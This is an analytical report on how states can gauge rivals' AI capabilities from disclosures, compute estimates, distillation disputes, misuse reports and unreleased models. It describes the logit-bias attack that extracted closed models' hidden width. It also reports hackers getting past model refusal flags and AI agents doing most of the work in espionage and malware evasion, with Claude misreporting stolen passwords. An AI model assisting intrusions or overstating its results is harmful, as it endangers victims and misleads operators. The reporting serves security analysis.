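For a rival state, a system card can be more useful than a table of scores because it covers the abilities that matter most for security. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat a test of a closed model with its safeguards removed, and the developer may leave out the details of a dangerous test for good reason. A developer has little to gain from inventing a weakness or an embarrassing failure, so admissions of these are more credible than its boasts. But admitting to a dangerous ability can also be good advertising. When Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was too good at hacking for immediate release,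 it was also claiming that the model was very good.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary disclosures into legal duties.

| Law | In force | Main public disclosure | Maximum penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
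| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Summary of training data | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each must publish basic information, such as the intended uses, when it releases a new frontier model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks for each model and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act closely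 follows California's law, but gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Developers have an incentive to overstate what a model can do when they market it, but the ban mostly applies to understatement. A company would break the law if it published a report calling its model harmless when it knew the model could carry out a major cyberattack, but SB 53 wouldn't stop it from publishing only its eight best coding scores out of 20. A foreign analyst can therefore put somewhat more trust in a large American company's statement that its model lacks a dangerous ability than in its claim to have the best programming model. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in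 revenue, though, and the company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation. Companies may also remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security from what they publish, provided they describe in general terms what they removed and why.

The EU AI Act requires more information but makes less of it public. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing, including the test results, and give this documentation to the European Commission on request. Open-weight developers are exempt unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data. The fines in the table apply to misleading information supplied to the Commission, not to benchmark scores in a press release.

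The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese companies, so the Commission could in principle demand test results from Z.ai or DeepSeek that the US government has no power to obtain. The Act does not apply to AI that a state develops or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

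## What does a released model reveal about its training compute, cost and methods?

The EU and California both base some of their rules on how much compute a model's training took, but many developers keep the figure secret. A rival state would also like to know it, because it suggests how many more such models the developer could train, what a larger one would cost and whether restrictions on chip sales are slowing the developer down. Outsiders can estimate training compute to within a factor of two for some open-weight models, but they can do little better than guess for most closed ones.

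### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts the arithmetic. For each token of text, a model multiplies each parameter it uses by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, which produces a prediction. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, put the backward pass at about twice the work of the forward pass, or four operations per parameter. The total is six, so

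C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which means that their parameters are divided into many groups (the experts) and only a few groups work on any one token. N includes only these active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure 18 times too high. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor for short texts but grows with text length.

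The second method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or between 3.0 and 5.0 × 10²⁴ at 30 to 50 percent utilisation. The first method's estimate falls within that range and implies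 33 percent utilisation.

The match is a little lucky. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak speed. An analyst who used the 8-bit peak and a typical utilisation would have estimated 6 to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is two to three times too high. The check also depends on DeepSeek's honesty, because outsiders can read N from the weights but have to take D and the chip-hours on trust. DeepSeek would have had to falsify both numbers consistently to deceive them.

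Analysts can also combine the two methods to estimate a missing number. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for the South Korean government's sovereign AI project, gives 33 billion active parameters and a training schedule of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. With a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and typical utilisation, the training run would take 2.1 to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 6N gives a training set of 11 to 18 trillion tokens.

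### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek also estimated that training V3 cost just under $5.6 million. Heise's *DeepSeek* explains that the company calculated this using a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour. The run used 2,048 chips, so it would have lasted about 57 days.

That figure covers the official training of one model. DeepSeek said explicitly that it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* therefore blames the misunderstanding more on the public reaction than on the company. The figure also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, 11 times the notional rent.

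SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research. If the estimate is right, V3's final run used about 4 percent of the chips for two months.

The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what another company would pay to repeat the run if it already had the data and knew exactly what to do, but not of what a state would have to spend to create a second DeepSeek.

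The same problem affects other companies. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research compute with the cost of training the models they released. For the two Chinese companies, it matched spending to models released a quarter later, since a developer does most of the work on a model some months before release. Final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three companies. Even if an analyst perfectly estimated the training compute of every released model, they still wouldn't know how the developer used most of its research compute.

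### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot did not disclose the model's number of active parameters when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. One estimate in *On Kimi K3*, a discussion on LessWrong, used 65 billion, but the true number was 104 billion. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and training data, the amount of data rises in proportion to the number of active parameters, so training compute rises with the square of that number. On that assumption, a compute estimate based on 65 billion would have been too low by a factor of 2.6.

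The weights established the parameter count, N, but they contain no record of the number of training tokens, D. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its platform, lists the size of the training data as undisclosed, and Moonshot AI gave neither a token count nor chip-hours in its launch announcement. Moonshot may have had more than commercial reasons for leaving out the hardware. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls.

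We can guess D, the number of tokens Kimi K3 was trained on, from the ratio of training tokens to parameters in other models. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 480 per active parameter. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. Those laws, a 2022 recipe for using compute efficiently, recommend roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so recent models have used roughly 400.

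| Assumption about Kimi K3's training data | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| As much as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 400 tokens per active parameter | 42 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| As many per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The lowest estimate is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest is about three times that. The run would have cost between $16 million and $53 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. Moonshot presumably used more data for a larger model, which makes the lowest estimate the least likely.

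The release reveals more about methods. The weights show how Moonshot changed the architecture, including the increase from 384 experts to 896. The company says that its changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that Kimi K3 needed about 40% as many operations to reach the same prediction error on text kept out of training. If so, Kimi K3's training was equivalent to training Kimi K2 with between 8 and 26 times as much compute.

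A rival could test part of this claim by training small models with each design. But Moonshot credits some of the gain to better training and data recipes, and it did not release the data. Lower prediction error also does not always bring a proportional improvement on a particular task.

### Guessing the compute of closed models

If the model is closed, outsiders have to guess N as well. They can estimate an upper limit from the model's output speed, because the chips normally have to read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. If the hardware reads M bytes per second, each parameter takes b bytes and a customer receives s tokens per second, N can be no larger than M/(bs). At 8 trillion bytes per second, one byte per parameter and 80 tokens per second, the limit is 100 billion active parameters.

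Each of those inputs is uncertain, however. The limit doubles if the provider stores each parameter in half a byte, and it may be several times higher if the provider spreads the model over more chips. It is higher again if a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, because the chips then read the parameters once for several tokens.

Price is a worse guide. In AISI's tests, the same number of tokens cost 71 times as much with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives V4 Pro's active parameter count as 49 billion. If price were proportional to active parameters, Opus 4.5 would have 3.5 trillion of them, 34 times as many as Kimi K3. That is hardly credible, so profit margins and discounts must account for much of the difference. Moonshot, for example, charges $3 per million tokens of new input to Kimi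 K3 but $0.30 for input it has already processed and stored.

Even a good estimate of the parameter count, N, leaves the number of training tokens, D, unknown. If an analyst could be wrong about each by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, in either direction. The highest plausible estimate of compute is then about 22 times the lowest.

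Analysts can also estimate a model's training compute by extending a trend. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown by a factor of about 4.2 per year, with an 80 percent range of 3.7 to 4.6, which implies 14-fold to 21-fold growth over two years. That range is narrow because it describes the average trend, and any one company's model could be well above or below it. The *Epoch Database Guide* describes a separate confidence rating for the values recorded for each model. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, the entry for GPT-5.2 gives no figure for training compute and has a confidence rating of "Unverified".

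An analyst can also look for open-weight models with similar test scores and assume that the closed model needed similar compute. This is unreliable because models differ in efficiency, as with the 2.5-fold gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. The method is also circular if a state wants to use compute to check capability, because the compute estimate comes from test scores.

Estimating a laboratory's capability from its compute can also mislead. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recalls that SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which early assessments put level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so SemiAnalysis was not exactly wrong, but a government relying on its judgement would probably have expected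 a larger gap.

### How APIs leaked a model's width

For a time, outsiders could use the ordinary API to measure the exact hidden dimension, or width, of several closed OpenAI models, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

The hidden dimension, h, is the length of the list of numbers that a model multiplies by a fixed matrix, in its last step, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while h is typically a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary freely. If an attacker collects the scores for many random prompts, the first h sets will be independent of one another, and every later set will be a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent sets gives h. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048.

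The APIs returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not all the scores, but they also let customers raise the score of any token, a feature called logit bias. The attacker could use this to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and so work out all the scores. Measuring the width of OpenAI's small model ada (1,024) cost $1, and measuring babbage's (2,048) cost $2. The attack also worked on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those results and asked the researchers not to publish them.

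OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested defences such as adding noise to the scores or refusing requests that combine logit bias with token probabilities. A provider could also make a model look wider than it is. The researchers did this with GPT-2 Small by adding meaningless extra dimensions to the last step, which made it look 1,024 wide instead of 768.

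A model's width, or hidden dimension, is a limited clue to its size. According to Neurohive, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 both have a hidden dimension of 7,168, but K3 has more than three times as many active parameters, so a rival that could measure only width would have missed the growth.

### Training that the formula misses

In the estimates above, 6ND covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Generating each attempt takes two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes six. If the model generates G tokens and learns from all of them, this takes about 8NG operations, and D includes none of those tokens.

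Reinforcement learning could be a small addition to Kimi K3's training compute or the larger part of the total. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for the model to work in during training and evaluation. If Moonshot used nearly all of them for training and the model wrote 100,000 tokens in each, reinforcement learning took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the lowest estimate for pre-training. At a million tokens each, it took about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the highest estimate. The hardware method is also less dependable for reinforcement learning, because chips generally achieve lower utilisation when generating text than in pre-training.

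The public file also doesn't show how many models were trained to produce it. According to Neurohive, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine expert models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. An outsider who counted only the final model's training would miss the cost of training the nine experts.

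Synthetic data, meaning training text that AI models write, causes a similar undercount. Earlier Kimi models wrote worked examples of complex tasks to train Kimi K3, and Moonshot then checked the examples in several stages. Writing a token takes a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it. But if the developer keeps only one token in ten, writing the text takes more than three times as many operations as training on the kept tokens, and D includes only those tokens.

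Two models with equal training compute can differ a good deal in what they achieve if one reasons for longer. Kimi K3, for example, offers low, high and maximum reasoning effort. A state that wants to know how widely a rival could use its best model therefore also needs to know how many chips the rival has to run it. Moonshot gave a hint about its own supply when it paused new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch because it was short of compute.

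### Whose capability is it?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can make a developer seem more capable than it is. Even an accurate estimate of the distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute another company used to train the stronger model. A state that overlooked this could conclude that its rival had learned to build frontier models cheaply, when the rival might only be able to imitate another company's models.

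Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale" distillation using millions of exchanges with American models. On 8 September, three US security agencies made the same charge against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

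In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not illegal in itself, and Moonshot used a form of it to combine its own nine expert models. The dispute is over using a competitor's model as the teacher, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service.

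Establishing whether Chinese developers used distillation is easier than establishing how much it helped their models. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several.

Chinese companies have a motive to train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments. Good answers could save these companies some of that work.

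The volume of copied text is probably small, though. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each would come to 50 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the data Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Distillation on that scale could not replace pre-training, but it could matter a great deal afterwards, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use software tools.

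Kimi K3's test results don't settle whether it learned from Claude Fable 5, the model Moonshot allegedly copied. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But the lead was 44 points, which means people would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 56 percent of the time. A model that learned from Fable 5 and then had further training could plausibly achieve that.

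thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, observed that the model's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and doubted that its practical performance was much better than its size would predict. This counts against a sudden boost from copying Fable 5, which had been on sale for only about 18 days. It does not rule out a steady contribution from distillation over several years, because that would already be part of the trend.

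Hacking ability is a better test of distillation, because Anthropic's filters block most hacking requests. The Decoder took Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the distillation theory. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base model, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. That improvement is unlikely to have come from Fable 5's filtered answers. Some of it may still have come indirectly from American models, since Moonshot found that hacking ability grew with general programming skill, and Anthropic sells programming help to almost anyone.

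## What does AI use in cyber and influence operations reveal about a state?

Hacking, surveillance and propaganda campaigns give outsiders some evidence of how a state actually uses AI. This can differ from what the country's companies are able to build, because a government may hardly use their excellent models, or may run its operations on another country's. Most of the evidence comes from American companies that caught foreign operators using their models, so outsiders know a lot about some operations and nothing about others.

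### How outsiders find out

A provider can read what a customer asked, what the model answered and which commands it ran. Automated filters flag suspicious accounts for investigators to follow up. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Providers often see an operation while its operators are still preparing it, before any victim has noticed. They see much less once the operators use the results outside the provider's service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company relies on public sources and other firms' data to learn what happened next.

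Operators usually hide behind false accounts and VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), but many reveal their identity or methods in their work. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies named their institutions in conversations with Claude and left official branding in the footers of their documents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

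Security firms start with malware, hacked machines and the servers that control them. They can often identify the victims and the attackers' tools, but they need luck to learn whether an AI model wrote the tools. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hunt followed known control servers to an unprotected directory that held the operators' logs. The researchers learned from the logs that a China-linked espionage campaign had been using Claude Code together with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

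An operator's own working files can be even more informative. Uren describes how OALABS Research obtained a copy of a hacker's working directory from a machine he was using for attacks. The hacker had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him hack at least 14 companies. His CV, which he had edited on the same machine, identified him as a young man in Addis Ababa. OALABS could see his use of both models, while each model's developer could see only his use of its own.

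Leaked company documents show what a supplier offers to governments. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure from the surveillance company S2T that reporters had found in leaked Colombian military files. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform for S2T or on its behalf, and the platform closely matched the brochure. The account's activity showed that someone was building the product, which the brochure alone could not establish. Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets.

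### The Claude campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

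Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. The company inferred the share from the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but did not publish a calculation. In one example it gave, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed between 1 and 14 percent of the working time in these two examples. Working time does not measure the importance of their role, since they made the decisions on which everything else depended.

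Claude was also unreliable at hacking. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

Several security specialists doubted the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card dismissed it as marketing and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other defenders can use to search their own networks for the same attackers. Dan Tentler doubted that the attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) notes that many in the industry thought AI's actual role was unclear.

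Beaumont's objection is hard to answer, because without those traces other firms had little to check. Tentler's looks weaker given the files from Addis Ababa. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around every flag. Models of that period evidently did cooperate with attackers. But the files cannot confirm the figure of 80 to 90 percent or the Chinese state's involvement. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, attributes the campaign more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" group.

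### A propaganda campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

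The user's status reports revealed more than the plan. According to them, 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and other provinces had similar teams. The teams in the user's province had experimented with AI models on their own computers, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm which models they used, but on several websites it found an unusual hashtag from the reports, next to images that its own models did not seem to have made. OpenAI would probably have had no record of the campaign if the user had not wanted help with these documents.

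The campaign reached hardly anyone. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. In another report, the user wrote that his unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments.

A poor result like this can have causes other than poor AI. In a Russian operation that OpenAI also investigated, ChatGPT wrote seven tweets in response to a single prompt, and six accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. The accounts that posted them had more than 600,000 followers and 827 followers respectively, which probably explains most of the difference.

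### Espionage, surveillance and weapons in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole the development software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rewrote it until the products no longer did. People stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows, though Anthropic gave no percentage this time.

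Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July, so another company had seen part of this operation for itself. That and the indicators of compromise Anthropic published make the account easier to trust than the one from 2025.

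The surveillance cases show how much labour AI can save a government. In China, an intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once needed many teams of analysts. By 2026 it was a single office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Mali has no frontier AI developer, and an analyst who looked only at its domestic models would have missed this capability.

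Anthropic also described six cases of work related to conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket. It test-fired one, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. In China, a researcher with apparent links to the Academy of Military Sciences built software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, he changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The case is evidence of what interests Chinese military researchers, but Anthropic could not see whether the armed forces used the software.

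Sophisticated operations do not always come from a state. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month. Anthropic concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. An analyst who credits every advanced operation to a rival's intelligence service could easily overestimate that service.

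### Why would a state use a rival's model?

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so operators there have to go to some trouble to use it. They may do so because they have nothing as good at home, but they might also like Claude Code, or find it easier to buy access than to set up their own model. They might want deniability, because an attack using stolen access to an American service looks like the work of the account's real owner. Or their government might have a better system and save it for more important targets, since each use gives a victim a chance to discover it. Many of the people Anthropic caught were contractors, freelancers or junior staff, who would be unlikely to have access to such a system.

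These possibilities make the use of a foreign model weak evidence that a state lacks a comparable one of its own. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to have or lack a domestic model as good as Claude. If its operators would use Claude 90 percent of the time when they lack such a model and 60 percent of the time when they have one, seeing them use Claude raises the probability that they lack one from 50 percent to only 60 percent. The analyst also needs evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

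If operators' work stops or gets much worse when they lose access to a foreign model, they probably depended on it. The campaign against Takaichi began within about two weeks of ChatGPT's refusal, although nobody can say whether ChatGPT would have improved it. The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant ended his design work but not the surveillance. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. In Mali and Yemen, Claude seems to have sped up development but not to have been needed afterwards.

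The tasks that operators send to foreign models are also useful evidence. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing (sending fraudulent messages) that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. They may have thought ChatGPT was better at the design work and DeepSeek was good enough for the rest. The Chinese air-defence researcher had a model on an internal network but still showed his Taiwan scenario to an American company by using Claude. Either Claude offered something the internal model did not, or he was careless.

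Analysts can also test whether a domestic model would have been good enough. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares several Claude models with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on relevant tasks. Lower numbers are better for the first two tasks in the table.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
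| Locating a photograph (median error) | 37 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating a person from a week of posts (median error) | 20 km | 22 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Guiding a simulated drone to a parked vehicle (hits) | 70% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Guiding it to a moving vehicle (hits) | 20% | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |

A Chinese analyst trying to locate people from their posts would have gained little by using Claude, but an engineer working on drone guidance would have had good reason to prefer Opus 5. The gap may have been wider for many of the operators Anthropic caught, because they were working before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. However, Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and the drone tests were only simulations.

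The choice between American models can mislead analysts too. Anthropic found that employees of Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. An analyst would have been wrong to assume that the employees needed nothing better than Opus 4.6.

Some operators do not know which model they are using. A user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person's movements. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had secretly passed the request to Claude, along with almost 300,000 others in ten days. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some of its customers' requests, including some from a person working with data from a Russian defence agency. Someone who saw only Claude's records would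 think these users preferred an American model, but they had chosen Chinese ones. The users themselves may have come to overestimate Chinese AI. Anthropic competes with both companies, and its evidence comes from its own records.

### What providers cannot see

A government that runs DeepSeek, Kimi or a secret national model on its own computers leaves no record with any provider. If an agency did 5 percent of its AI work on American models and the providers detected half of that, they would see 2.5 percent of the agency's work. That sample would not be representative, because providers are more likely to catch careless users and a sensible agency would keep its most secret work off foreign computers.

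Even a state's use of American models is spread across several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly use several models. OpenAI and Anthropic once found that they had each been watching the same group. Neither could have seen everything the group did with AI, so companies that share their findings can learn more than each would alone.

Providers also publish only some of the cases they find. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published cases therefore make foreign governments' use of Claude look more hostile than it generally is.

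Counting misuse cases by country would be no better a guide to capability. A government that uses Claude with Anthropic's agreement would not normally appear in a report on misuse. A rise in Chinese cases could mean that China is using AI more, that providers have become better at detecting its use, or that Chinese operators have become careless. A fall could mean that operators have switched to domestic models, which would be a sign of growing capability.

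### Recognising AI without the provider's records

It is hard to tell from a text alone whether AI wrote it. One user who produced pro-Russian articles for African websites told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A Ghanaian website published one of the articles after someone had deleted the dashes, leaving garbled sentences. OpenAI could identify the article because it had the original to compare it with. If a government ran a model on its own computers, nobody outside the government could make that comparison.

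Connecting one operation to another is also uncertain. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese operation had posted images that accounts in another had shared earlier, but it judged that this was not enough to prove a connection.

It is no easier to tell from a cyberattack how the attacker used AI. The hackers in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and Anthropic found that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. A victim may notice that an attacker is working very fast, but ordinary scanning software is also fast. Anthropic could tell that Claude was making decisions because it had records of the operators' requests and Claude's actions.

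It is even harder to work out how strong the model was. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period covered by its 2026 report. The attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Uren thinks that by June 2026 the hacker in Addis Ababa could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine. A successful attack on a poorly defended company therefore shows only that the attacker's AI met a low minimum, because by then almost any government could have downloaded a model that was good enough.

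Such operations are better evidence of how well a state has learned to use AI. Anthropic found that the most dangerous of the 832 accounts stood out for how their users organised the AI's work rather than for the users' technical skill. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write a manual on AI for its staff. Two Iranian units that shared no code or personnel both used Claude to build software for the same national surveillance system. Both governments could apply much of that experience to a stronger model, including one that outsiders have never seen.

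## How far ahead are the models that laboratories do not release?

Developers use their newest models before anyone else can, so the best public model is often not the best that exists. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, written soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney called these internal models America's greatest technological advantage and also a serious vulnerability. They argued that dangerous skills such as hacking and designing biological weapons appear in internal models first, and that these models increasingly help with the research that produces their successors. If so, a rival that judged American AI by the models it could buy would underestimate it. It is hard to estimate by how much, because outsiders can seldom tell when an unreleased model was built and can hardly ever test one.

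### Unknown, announced or restricted

An unreleased model may be unknown to the public, announced but unavailable to outsiders, or available only to selected users, such as security firms.

The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos Preview by accident. Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud Signal Major AI Capabilities Race* reports that nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of them about Mythos, had become accessible through an unsecured data store. At that point outsiders had only Anthropic's own descriptions of the model. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos and gave it to selected partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. The partners could now judge the model for themselves, and CAISI could measure it.

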